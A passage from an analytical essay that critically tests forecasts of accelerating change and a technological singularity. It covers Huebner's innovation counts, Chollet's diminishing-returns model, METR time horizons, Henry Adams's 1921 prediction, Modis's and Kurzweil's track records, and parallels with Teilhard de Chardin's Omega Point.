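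The same problem arises with computers. A 1.5-kilogram laptop that draws 30 watts uses 20 watts per kilogram, only slightly more than a brain. Its bare processor weighs perhaps a gram and can use ten watts, or 10,000 watts per kilogram. Either number could go on the chart, but the processor's would make the curve rise far more steeply.

Critics also doubt that power per kilogram measures complexity. A resting mouse uses about 8 watts per kilogram, four times as much as a human being, because small warm-blooded animals lose heat quickly. A candle flame uses more than either. Chaisson treats such cases as variation around a broad trend, and the difference between stars and animals is certainly large enough to outweigh them. But the acceleration depends on plotting each kind of system at the date it first appeared, and the series is still a list of milestones that someone has to choose, such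 as plants, people and cities rather than plants and mice.

### Counting innovations

Historians of technology have compiled lists of thousands of innovations, which should depend less on single choices than a list of 27. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, used one with more than 7,200 entries. His paper *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) divided the number of innovations in each decade by the world population and found that the rate rose until about 1873 and then fell. By 2005 it was about seven important innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. US patents per head of population had peaked in 1915. Huebner compared technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches people had already found, leaving mostly twigs.

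The decline depends on dividing by population. Seven innovations per billion people comes to about four a year worldwide in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, so the total rose elevenfold while the rate per person stayed the same. A countdown chart shows events per year for the whole world, and by that measure Huebner's data also show events becoming more frequent. The disagreement is about the cause, because von Foerster argued that a larger population makes each person more productive, while Huebner's figures show each person becoming less productive.

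Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary, with no basis as a measure of innovation. The objection is reasonable, though he himself offers fifteen lists of milestones as evidence. The futurist John Smart replied in *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World* (2005) that more and more innovation happens inside machines and complex systems, where people who compile histories do not notice it. A modern car contains thousands of improvements that no chronology lists. Smart may well be right, but his claim would be difficult to test without another way of counting innovations. The compilers' hesitation over recent events would also lower the counts for the last few decades.

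Economists avoid the list by comparing research effort with a measured result. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) examined Moore's law, among other cases. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the time of their study each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in crops and medicine. This fits Huebner's twigs better than Kurzweil's feedback, in which every advance makes the next one easier. Steady exponential growth in computing came from a rapidly growing workforce, and Kurzweil's equations leave out the limits on the supply of researchers.

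### Chollet's argument for linear progress

The software engineer and AI researcher François Chollet had made a similar case eight years earlier, from general impressions rather than data. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he accepts that discoveries help later researchers and that the resources of science have exploded. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then rose about tenfold every 50 years. Yet in his view, physics advanced somewhat less between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He concludes that exponential effort yields linear progress, because each important discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next.

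To show how this could happen, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with a fixed amount of effort to use, and choose the best set of remaining discoveries they can make with it. On average, the first achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He interprets this as an exponential decline in what each newcomer can contribute.

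The simulation's totals for one, two and three researchers are 801, 1,111 and 1,357. They fit a square-root rule very well, since multiplying 801 by the square roots of 1, 2 and 3 gives 801, 1,133 and 1,387. They do not fit an exponential decline, in which each researcher's added impact would fall by the same factor, because the second researcher achieves 39 per cent as much as the first but the third achieves 79 per cent as much as the second. Under a square-root rule, four times as many researchers achieve twice as much. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, total impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the field runs out of discoveries. The simulation supports the diminishing returns that Bloom and his colleagues measured, but it does not produce linear progress.

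Chollet applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster at finding the next, but each is also a smaller improvement than the one before, by a constant factor. The total improvement therefore approaches a ceiling, and the AI stops getting faster. It could sustain linear progress if its computing power grew exponentially. He allows that progress might look exponential at first if there were many large discoveries to make.

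The conclusion follows from the constant factor, which a believer in an intelligence explosion would dispute. If the value of discoveries falls more slowly than the AI speeds up, the same model gives an explosion. Chollet says that his model needs data he did not have time to gather, and he later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as support. His argument is most useful for identifying the two quantities that matter: how fast research gets harder and how fast the researchers multiply.

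### What a few decades of computing can show

Computing is the best measured of these quantities but has the shortest history. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that computing power had grown by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. He found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, after which progress became rapid. Recent rates depend on the hardware. Kurzweil's doubling time is about 16 months, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found that the computing speed a dollar buys in graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, doubled only about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021.

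Neither rate fits a simple hyperbola, on which a quantity doubles in half the time left before it becomes infinite. A quantity on this curve with a doubling time of 16 months would become infinite in 32 months. Kurzweil's series, which starts in 1939, is exponential, as he says, regardless of how the milestones are spaced.

Eighty years is one fifty-millionth of the time since life began. A record of that length can show that one industry has grown at a steady rate, or that a hyperbola with its singularity in the 2020s no longer fits the data, as the population figures showed. It cannot show that the same law governed the Cambrian explosion, because the thing it measures did not exist then. Even a steady trend may not extend back before its data begin.

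METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Counting back from there at the same pace gives a meaningless horizon of one microsecond in 2007.

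The trend has sped up, however. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, a level the best systems have reached. Other estimates from 2026 are nearer four months. A hyperbola requires doubling times to shorten, but these have shortened far too slowly for a simple one. A simple hyperbola with a doubling time of seven months in 2019 would have reached infinity within about 14 months.

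A self-sustaining speed-up, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, should make progress accelerate repeatedly. The research group Epoch AI compiles an index from many benchmarks, and it shows one acceleration so far. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 show a similar rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

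During the same period, AI systems took over a growing share of the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company's own models made these ratings. Six months may be too short for this change to affect finished systems. Developers have also been spending much more on computing, which could explain the steady slope without any feedback.

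Software development shows where such feedback might stall. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. The tools had sped up coding much more than the other steps between an idea and a product that people use.

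## What happened when the predicted dates arrived

Several of the predicted dates have passed. Von Foerster's population forecast was easy to check, because censuses showed world population departing from his curve decades before its doomsday in November 2026. Forecasts of milestones are harder to check because nobody measures milestones, so when a date passes without an obvious one, the forecaster can still argue about what should have counted.

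### Henry Adams and the year 1921

The first of these countdowns to run out was in an essay that Henry Adams dated 1 January 1909. After his death, his brother Brooks published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

Adams borrowed the word "phase" from physical chemistry, in which ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and applied it to human thought. He looked for sharp changes of direction and found one he believed nobody disputed, the turn from religious to mechanical explanations of the world between 1500 and 1700. To connect the phases, he used the "law of squares" from electricity, under which the average speed of each phase is the square of the previous phase's speed. He gave no evidence that thought obeys this law, and wrote that an ignorant student could only guess what a trained physicist would do.

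Adams then applied the rule in reverse to the length of the phases, so that each lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The Religious Phase before it must therefore have lasted 300², or 90,000 years, close to the 100,000 he thought anthropologists would ask for. The Electric Phase should last √300 years, which he rounded to seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase should last the square root of that, a little over four years, so thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

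Adams left open what would happen at the limit. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or it might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as water turning to vapour. Neither happened in 1921. On a generous reading, Einstein's general theory of relativity of 1915 fits Adams's expectation that thought in the last phase would become pure mathematics, though the theory did not need the ether that gave the phase its name. Physicists went on to quantum mechanics within a few years.

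Adams also considered what would follow if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, to 2000. The next two phases would then take 20 and about 4.5 years, and the series would end in about 2025. He called the difference negligible. The length of the last phase does change little, but its end date moves by 104 years. He thought a physicist might equally well end the Mechanical Phase around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. The series would then end around 1890, before he wrote the essay. In every version the series ends twenty to twenty-five years after the Mechanical Phase, so the predicted date depends on when Adams chose to end that phase. His 2025 date is close to several later forecasts of the singularity only because he extended the phase by a round century.

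Another defect of the square root is that its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the same span measured as 30 decades gives about 5.5 decades, or 55 years.

| Unit for the square root | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
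| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

Adams gives no reason in the essay to measure the phases in years rather than decades. Their lengths also don't add up to a finite total, as they would if each phase were half as long as the last. Repeated square roots approach one, so further phases would last about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and then about a year each for ever. Adams stopped at the fourth phase because he equated thought about the ether with thought about thought itself, and believed nothing lay beyond it.

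### From 2004 to 2018

Panov put the end of his series at 2004, give or take 15 years, so even the latest date he allowed passed in 2019. Continuing his progression from 1991, the date of the last transition on his list, gives further transitions around 1999, 2002 and 2003, or around 2008, 2015 and 2017 if the series ends in 2019. Korotayev's 2018 refit of the list added no transition after 1991 and moved the end date to 2027. Panov had warned against using the formula for serious prediction, so the missed date counts against the formula more than against him.

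In 2020, Modis revisited his 2002 forecasts. His exponential fit had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he had seen none. His logistic fit implied one around 2033. He took this as confirmation that there is no need for a singularity.

The logistic curve's gap of 38 years, added to 1995, the date of the Internet, gives 2033. The 2002 paper counts all its dates back from 2000, and adding 38 years to that gives 2038. Both dates come from the same forecast, but 2033 is the better reading because the gap starts at the previous milestone.

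The starting point matters more for the exponential fit, because the gaps between its milestones are short. Counted from 2000, its first three milestones fall in 2013, 2020 and 2023, and the series converges around 2025, instead of 2020 when counted from 1995. Modis mixed the two counts in 2012. He wrote that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, which holds only when counting from 2000, and that such events were already overdue, which holds only when counting from 1995.

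If Modis's tally is right, it rules out the exponential fit. It gives little support to the logistic fit, because the first date that fit predicted had not yet arrived. A constant gap of 45 years between milestones, with no peak or decline, would have passed the same test.

### Who decides what counts as a milestone

Modis made the count of zero himself, and he had a forecast at stake. Someone who wanted to save the exponential fit could fairly easily find events to match its dates. For 2008, they could cite smartphones, which spread after the first iPhone came out in 2007. For 2015, they could cite new gene-editing tools and deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that took over speech and image recognition in the 2010s. Early large language models, systems trained to predict text, appeared in 2018.

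Modis would reply that these are too small. In 2022, he acknowledged many lesser milestones since 1995 but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This is defensible as an opinion about the smartphone but harder to defend as a measurement, because his entry for 1950 bundles several advances together and few single inventions look large beside it. He also expected the 2033 milestone to be a cluster of advances, and it would be easy to assemble a cluster for 2015.

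In his 2025 paper, Modis repeats a story from 2012, when a woman told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was just as important as the Internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and whether people in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. He says he published the passage over the vehement objections of the book's editor. The test is a good one, but his own entries for recent decades cannot pass it either. He also argues in the 2025 paper that people recognise most milestones instantly, as they did with the Internet and AI, and sometimes in advance, as with nuclear energy, so none from recent times is likely to be missing. That would make the woman's opinion of Facebook evidence, but if recognition takes centuries, his count of none in 2020 was premature.

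Modis (2026) in effect concedes the point about Facebook by including social media in the last of the fourteen milestones in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. That milestone is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", dated 2023. Social media had spread around the world well before then. Modis's stated rule is to date a milestone from when society began to feel its impact significantly, which for social media would be around 2010. As a separate milestone, it would have fallen close to the first date predicted by the exponential fit, but as part of a cluster dated 2023 it has no effect on the score.

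Accepting AI as a milestone also changes how much weight the 2020 verdict deserves. Modis had named AI as a likely part of the 2033 milestone, and by his dating it arrived ten years early. In 2025 he described that forecast as AI appearing "by 2033", which makes an early arrival a success. But the abstract of the 2020 review says "around 2033", and a ten-year error on a 38-year gap is considerable. The exponential fit still did worse, since its first milestone was 15 years late.

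Outside judges could settle such disputes, and Modis looked for some. He wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences, and the 2025 paper names four scientists, two of them laureates, who each suggested one or two additions. But they saw his list before making suggestions, and he counts their silence about the entries already on it as approval. Another of his lists came from ChatGPT, which is not a neutral source on the importance of AI. A better test would fix the judges and the number of entries beforehand, and would not tell the judges the forecast dates.

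### Schmidhuber's radical change of 2015

Schmidhuber expected the next radical change in computing by 2015, a quarter of a century after the Web, and predicted that some computers would match brains in raw computing power by then. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, ran at about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, somewhat more than Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. But computers had sped up more slowly than the factor of roughly 1,000 per decade that Schmidhuber assumed. The fastest machine of 2015 was only about 120 times as fast as that of 2005.

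He did not say what the radical change would be. Deep learning is the natural candidate, and his research group contributed to it. In his 2006 paper he reported that its recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, had matched the standard methods at recognising spoken digits. By 2015 Google was using networks of that type for speech recognition. The forecast was fairly accurate for one made when most researchers had little interest in neural networks. Whether deep learning ranks with the Web or the program-controlled computer is a matter of opinion, and someone who dates the change from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would call the forecast seven years early.

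The longer list in the same paper counts back from 2040 in lifetimes and has an entry for 2020, a quarter of a lifetime before the end. Schmidhuber wrote there only that this point would come in a few years. Given the two dates and his 10 per cent margin, almost any advance in AI between 2012 and 2022 would fit. For the year 2000, he suggested a mathematical theory of universal AI, to which his own group had contributed, and asked whether people would one day consider it a milestone. Modis's list of 2026 has no such entry.

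### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has made far more forecasts than anyone else in this field, and he has scored them himself. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov pointed out seven predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book made 108 predictions for that year. By his count, 89 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 and 13 were essentially correct, meaning they would come true within a few years. Together these make up 94.4 per cent. Of the rest, three were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one, which he called tongue in cheek, was wrong.

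John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, examined this record in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). He wrote that most of the predictions have "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming small enough to wear in clothing. Rennie observed that if smartphones count, the prediction had come true before Kurzweil made it, since BlackBerry phones were on sale in 2002.

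Other cases depend on the meaning of ordinary words. Kurzweil had predicted that chips built in three dimensions would be common by 2009, and later said that many if not most chips were built this way. Rennie cited a forecast from a 2008 market survey that they would reach only about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted eyeglass displays that project images into the eye. He counted this as correct because such products existed, and said he had never claimed that they would be common.

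Rennie's charge needs qualifying, because most of the predictions were clear enough to fail. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports that in 2012 volunteers from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, scored 172 separate claims about 2009 from the same book. They judged 42 per cent true, 46 per cent false and only 12 per cent too vague to assess. The predictions become hard to falsify when Kurzweil interprets them afterwards, and the gap between 94 and 42 per cent is mostly the difference between generous and ordinary readings.

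In a second round in 2020, the volunteers assessed 105 claims about 2019 and judged 24 per cent true and 67 per cent false. They also found that many of the claims for 2009 that were judged false in 2012 had since come true. Kurzweil was often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. Such errors matter more for him than for most forecasters, because he began studying trends to get the timing of inventions right and his law is a claim about speed.

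Kurzweil based these predictions on the falling price of computing and his own judgement about which products people would adopt, not on a countdown chart. A chart of milestones can at most show when the next one is due, not what it will be. Whether his predictions came true is therefore not evidence for or against the milestone charts.

Computing has grown more slowly than Kurzweil projected in 2005. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that, on his projection, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. In his own later data, the figure is about a hundred times lower. At his current doubling time of 16 months, that is a delay of nine years. The delay is longer for later dates because his projection assumed faster doubling. The 10²⁶ calculations per second from which he derived 2045 would arrive around 2076. He has kept the 2045 date, but his newer book ties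 it to merging human brains with AI through a brain-computer interface instead of to that calculation.

Modis also made forecasts from measured trends, but he fitted S-curves too early and predicted too little growth. In 2012, he argued that the rush to the Internet was over for the time being. He thought use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 per cent of the population, would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union, and would level off at 33 per cent in the rest of the world in ten years, though he allowed for later growth once poorer countries had built the networks. By 2022, more than nine in ten people in the United States and the European Union were online, and well over half of people elsewhere. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow at most eightfold from the 3 billion or so on Intel's 2012 Poulson chip, but in 2023 Apple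 sold a laptop processor with 92 billion.

### The dates still open

Some of the remaining dates have clear conditions attached, and others acquire them only if somebody writes them down now.

| Date | Forecast | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Schmidhuber: another radical change, 12.5 years after 2015 | A change on the scale of the Web in or near those years | None by about 2030 |
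| 2027–2029 | Korotayev: the hyperbola ends and a long slowdown begins | Longer gaps after the 2020s on lists from later compilers | Gaps that go on shrinking through the 2030s |
| 2029 | Kurzweil: a machine passes a strict Turing test | A pass under the rules of his bet with Kapor | No pass by the end of the year |
| 2030 | Vinge: the latest date he would not find surprising for greater-than-human intelligence | Machines that outdo people at research in general, including the design of better machines | Machines that still depend on people for it |
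| 2040 | Schmidhuber: the Omega point | Radical changes around 2034 and 2037 as well | A gap of a decade or more in the 2030s |
| 2045 | Kurzweil: the Singularity | People extending their thinking with AI through a direct link to the brain, as a normal practice | Such links remaining rare or purely medical |
| 2050–2052 | Modis: the next milestone after AI | No event of that rank before about 2049, then a cluster | A milestone as important as the Internet in the 2030s |

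The 2029 bet is the best test on the list because two people who disagree wrote the rules together in advance. It tests Kurzweil's view of computing and AI, not the milestones on the charts.

In the curve Modis fitted in 2025, the gap between milestones is never shorter than about 26 years, so any new milestone of the first rank before 2049 would contradict his forecast. In 2002 he held that the rate of change had already reached its maximum, but in 2026 he calls it an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or decline.

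Korotayev's forecast has become harder to test. In HSE University's interview *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, he says that a singularity occurred in 2018 and that the world is now decelerating. He expects a new wave of acceleration to begin in 2030 and lead to another singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. This account is consistent with slower change before 2030, faster change after it, and a turning point at any time between the 2070s and the 2130s. The literal hyperbola is easier to judge. It implies that Panov's list should have gained four transitions by 2025, but the only new one that any of these compilers has since recorded is AI.

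## Whether one process links galaxies, life and computers

Anyone who forecasts from a countdown chart assumes that whatever produced the earlier milestones will also produce the next one. This is easy to accept for the transistor, the Web and AI, which all came out of one industry, but much less so for the Milky Way and the invention of writing. The straight line on the chart doesn't show that one process links these events, because unrelated events also fall on the line if their dates have the right spacing. Anyone arguing for a single process has to explain what is speeding up and how each stage makes the next one come sooner.

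### What is speeding up

The charts' compilers disagree about what links the events. Kurzweil says it is order, but he has no unit for measuring it. Panov follows the biosphere, and Schmidhuber follows the subjects that fill the major chapters of history books. Modis chose complexity, which he defines as the rate at which entropy grows. In 2025 he conceded that this definition does not always hold, because it wrongly assigns no complexity to a system in equilibrium, whose entropy no longer changes.

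Without an agreed answer, the charts are open to the basic objection that only a definite thing can accelerate. In a list of a glacier, a tortoise, a horse and a jet, each entry is faster than the one before, but nothing has sped up. The milestones likewise belong to a galaxy, single cells, African apes, cities in Mesopotamia and the electronics industry. If these are separate things, the line shows only that fast-changing things appeared later than slow-changing ones. That would still be worth explaining, but it gives no reason to expect something even faster to appear next, let alone on schedule.

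*Making AI Inevitable*, by the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), comes close to this objection when it discusses *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They argue that Suleyman avoids giving the cosmos a purpose only by turning technology into "a Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". They call this a reified metaphor, a figure of speech that the writer treats as a real object.

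Kurzweil's best answer is that information is what accelerates. In his 2005 book, he calls himself a "patternist". He points out that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks while their pattern continues, and he regards such patterns as the fundamental reality. On this view, a single body of information has passed from DNA to brains, books and computers. The case is good from the first cell onwards, since cells have copied DNA without a break for about four billion years and people taught one another long before they could write. But galaxies do not copy anything, so the first cell inherited no such record from the Milky Way.

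Information also has a unit, so this answer is partly testable. Kurzweil puts the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans at a few hundred thousand bytes. If it is 300,000 bytes and the two lines separated 5.1 million years ago, the date on Modis's list, the difference grew by about one byte every 17 years. A scribe with a clay tablet could write more than one byte in a few seconds. The comparison is rough, because natural selection filtered the genes and most writing is not filtered. Still, it suggests that the rate jumped abruptly when culture took over from genes, whereas the countdown chart shows a smooth line.

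### Feedback and the behaviour of gases

Kurzweil makes two arguments for a single process. He argues that change accelerates because each stage builds the tools for the next, and he compares technology to a gas to explain why its progress is predictable.

A gas is predictable because random differences between its molecules mostly cancel out. As a rule of thumb, the remaining relative error is one divided by the square root of the number of independent parts. That is about one part in a trillion for trillions of trillions of molecules, but about a fifth for 27 milestones, even if the milestones are as alike as molecules.

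A gas is also predictable because, however someone shakes its container, its pressure soon depends only on the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas. Feedback requires each stage to keep what earlier stages achieved, but a gas loses the effects of past disturbances and, left alone, settles down instead of speeding up. The comparison therefore gives no reason to expect acceleration.

An embryo would be a better comparison, because it builds on its earlier stages. Vidal (2009), in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*, describes a research community that looks for both unpredictable "evolutionary" processes and predictable "developmental" ones at every scale, including the cosmic. But biologists can predict how an embryo will grow because they have watched many others, and they know of only one history of life.

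### Less friction, more cooperation

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, by Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, offers a more detailed mechanism. Heylighen argues that because every living thing has limited matter, energy and time, those that achieve more with less tend to outcompete the rest. Selection therefore steadily reduces friction, by which he means any waste of resources as one thing acts on another. As friction falls, the effects of an action travel further. Striking the first in a row of hard, smooth billiard balls can set a dozen moving, whereas a row of clay balls stops after one. Similarly, a good idea that once died out in a village can now reach the whole world.

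As people's actions reach further, they get in each other's way, which Heylighen calls social friction. Selection works against this friction too, even if nobody intends it. An animal that flattens tall grass makes walking easier for others, who follow and flatten it more until there is a path. Traffic rules, markets and Wikipedia similarly coordinate people who may never meet. Progress accelerates because people can improve the solutions that others leave in the shared environment, and some of these improvements make it easier to spread solutions.

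Heylighen expects this process to lead to a higher level of organisation, as when single cells joined to form multicellular organisms. The new level would be a "global brain" made up of humanity and its technology. He mentions a singularity around 2040 but puts little weight on the date.

He compares speeds of communication to show that friction has fallen. A letter of 10,000 bytes that took a courier a month travelled at 0.03 bits per second, the telegraph managed about 3, and fibre-optic cables carry billions, a gain of some 100 billion times in 200 years. This compares a single letter with a whole cable. A rider with a thousand such letters in his bag carried 30 bits per second, ten times as much as the telegraph, whose real advantage was same-day delivery. The gain is still enormous, but its size depends on whether one counts a single letter or the whole bag.

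Heylighen takes the mathematics from a model by Korotayev and his colleagues. Population N grows towards a limit set by technology T, so dN/dt = a(bT − N)N. Technology grows faster when there are more inventors and more existing technology to build on, so dT/dt = cNT. If population stays close to its limit, N is about bT, and the two equations combine into dN/dt = cN², which gives a hyperbola without using a list of milestones.

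The model stopped working in the 1960s, when families became smaller. Heylighen suggests that the feedback then moved from the number of people to their health, education and wealth, which let each person innovate more. If so, technology should have kept growing hyperbolically, which he says productivity measures could show. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries over the past several decades. Heylighen deserves credit for making a testable claim, but the evidence so far is against it.

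### Testing the mechanisms along the chart

Both mechanisms require each stage to inherit something that makes the next one come sooner. This works better for some parts of the chart than for others.

| Part of the chart | What later stages inherit | Does it speed up the next stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way to first cell | Heavy elements from dead stars | No known way |
| First cell to first animals | DNA, and cells that live inside other cells | Plausibly, by making new combinations possible |
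| First animals to stone tools | Nerves and brains | Partly, since learning is faster than genetic change |
| Stone tools to writing | Skills that people teach | Yes, though slowly |
| Writing to computers | Records, printed books and machines | Yes, with direct evidence |

The evidence that earlier milestones helped produce later ones is best for recent history. Writing preserved knowledge beyond a lifetime, and printing gave scholars in different cities identical copies to compare and correct. Charles Babbage began designing calculating machines because he was frustrated by errors in printed mathematical tables, so one milestone supplied both the need and the material for another. But even in recent history, this feedback does not determine when the next milestone comes. China had printed books some seven centuries before Gutenberg, yet the Industrial Revolution began elsewhere.

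In biology, feedback has to work against an opposing trend. Bacteria can divide in less than an hour, while a human generation takes about 25 years, so natural selection had fewer chances per century to act on the lineage that led to people. Brains may have more than made up for this, because an animal that learns can adapt within its lifetime. The extinction of the dinosaurs is harder to explain by feedback. The asteroid's orbit had nothing to do with how complex life on Earth was, so no feedback could have set the date of the impact. Yet the asteroid milestone fits Modis's line as well as its neighbours do. The gap between it and the next milestone is 48 per cent of its age, close to the list's average of 54 per cent.

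It is hard to say what feedback would connect the galaxy to the first cell. Stars made carbon and oxygen from lighter elements and scattered them when they died, which later allowed rocky planets to form. One stage supplied materials for another, but a galaxy with more carbon does not make carbon any faster. Star formation across the universe peaked roughly ten billion years ago and has since fallen to about a tenth of that rate. The process that supplied the materials for life was therefore slowing for most of the time between the galaxy and the first cell, which is the first interval in the accelerating series.

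The dates do not suggest feedback either. Modis's full list puts the Big Bang 15.5 billion years ago, the Milky Way 5.5 billion years later and life on Earth 6 billion years after that, so the second gap is longer than the first. He also groups the origin of life with the formation of the solar system and the Earth as a single milestone. Much of the 6 billion years was the wait for one particular cloud of gas to collapse and form the Sun.

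Heylighen says his principles also apply to physics, because any system whose changes are not fully reversible tends to move from unstable states to stable ones. A collapsing gas cloud is one example. But his theory attributes acceleration to agents that build on what others have left in a shared environment, not to systems settling into stable states. He defines agents as people, organisations, robots, cells or other living things, so the acceleration cannot have begun before life.

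### A universe with a destination

Kurzweil's six epochs connect the stages and also give them a goal, which a history ending in 2005 would lack. In the sixth epoch, which has not happened, intelligence spreads through all matter and the universe "wakes up". Kurzweil calls this the "ultimate destiny" of both the Singularity and the universe. The earlier epochs become preparations for it, so atoms matter because they can carry information, and brains matter because they can make technology.

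Bess compares this vision with those of the philosopher Hegel and Teilhard de Chardin, and objects that humanity's future looks "frighteningly open-ended". Teilhard, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man*, which he finished in the late 1930s, that evolution produces ever greater complexity and consciousness until it reaches a final state, the Omega Point.

Schmidhuber uses the name Omega without its theology, only for the date at which a series of shrinking gaps ends. Before his 2006 countdown, he had used it in *The New AI* for the end of a series drawn from the history of computing alone, which he called a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) uses the symbol Ω for both the Omega Point and the technological singularity, which it treats as the same ideal end of human evolution. The two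 are very different, because Omega, the last letter of the Greek alphabet, suggests completion, whereas a series of gaps that adds up to 2040 gives no information about what happens after that year.

The magazine *Cabinet* (2017) found an "almost exact overlap" between Kurzweil's vision and Teilhard's. The philosopher Eric Steinhart compares them in more detail in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (2008). Kurzweil and Teilhard both link growing complexity to growing powers of mind, think that technology is accelerating, expect machines and people to form a thinking network around the planet, and see a godlike state ahead. Kurzweil writes that evolution moves "inexorably toward our conception of God, albeit never reaching this ideal". Some of the match comes from Steinhart sorting Teilhard's ideas under Kurzweil's six headings. He lists four past stages that Teilhard identified (stars,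 planets, life and intelligence), with no separate stage for technology.

Teilhard's and Kurzweil's accounts overlap, but they differ most over what drives the process and where it ends. Teilhard believed that all matter has a rudimentary mind and that a force he called radial energy drives it towards complexity. Kurzweil proposes no such force, only stages that build on one another. For Kurzweil, the merger of people with technology is the Singularity, after which intelligence spreads through space. Teilhard expected the merger to come earlier and considered expansion through space a dead end. He thought humanity would finally leave the material universe, a step he identified with the return of Christ. He was also sure that no disaster would stop evolution early, while Kurzweil warns that the Singularity will strengthen destructive impulses too.

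Later thinkers made the Omega Point more physical. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) explains that the physicist Frank Tipler revived it in a theory of a collapsing universe that gives its inhabitants unlimited memory and computation. In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is strong evidence against a collapse. Kurzweil's version avoids this problem because he leaves the outcome to future intelligence. Steinhart quotes his remark from 1999 that "the fate of the Universe is a decision yet to be made". Leaving the outcome open makes Kurzweil's version more cautious than Tipler's, but it also means that no observation made today could refute it.

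### From trend to destiny

Fisher and Severini trace how Kurzweil turned a trend into a destiny. He starts with microchips, treats successive S-curves as a law of all technology, extends the law back to the Big Bang, and finally presents the Singularity as the purpose of the whole sequence. Each step broadens the claim and makes a contingent future look more certain, although the evidence is still strongest for microchips. They find a more modest position in the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2009 that present trends would probably continue and that superintelligence was probably feasible, but that nobody could guarantee either.

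They are also concerned about the effects of the belief. Vinge had argued that competition would drive people to build superintelligent machines because the machines would give them such a large advantage. Fisher and Severini add that if such machines do become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that they were. This is plausible, and Moore's law is a precedent, since chip companies used it for decades to plan their research. Kurzweil's own book has a passage headed "Moore's Law: Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?". A milestone could then arrive on time because people expected it and raced to meet the date, which would make a chart look accurate even if its reasoning was wrong. However, expectations cannot explain the timing of the Cambrian explosion, so this mechanism too can account only for recent milestones.

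Fisher and Severini also criticise the other side, objecting that Modis treats S-curves as natural laws and so assumes what he should explain. But they go too far when they describe the main disagreements as beyond scientific proof. People once disagreed about whether world population would follow a hyperbola too, and census data settled the question.

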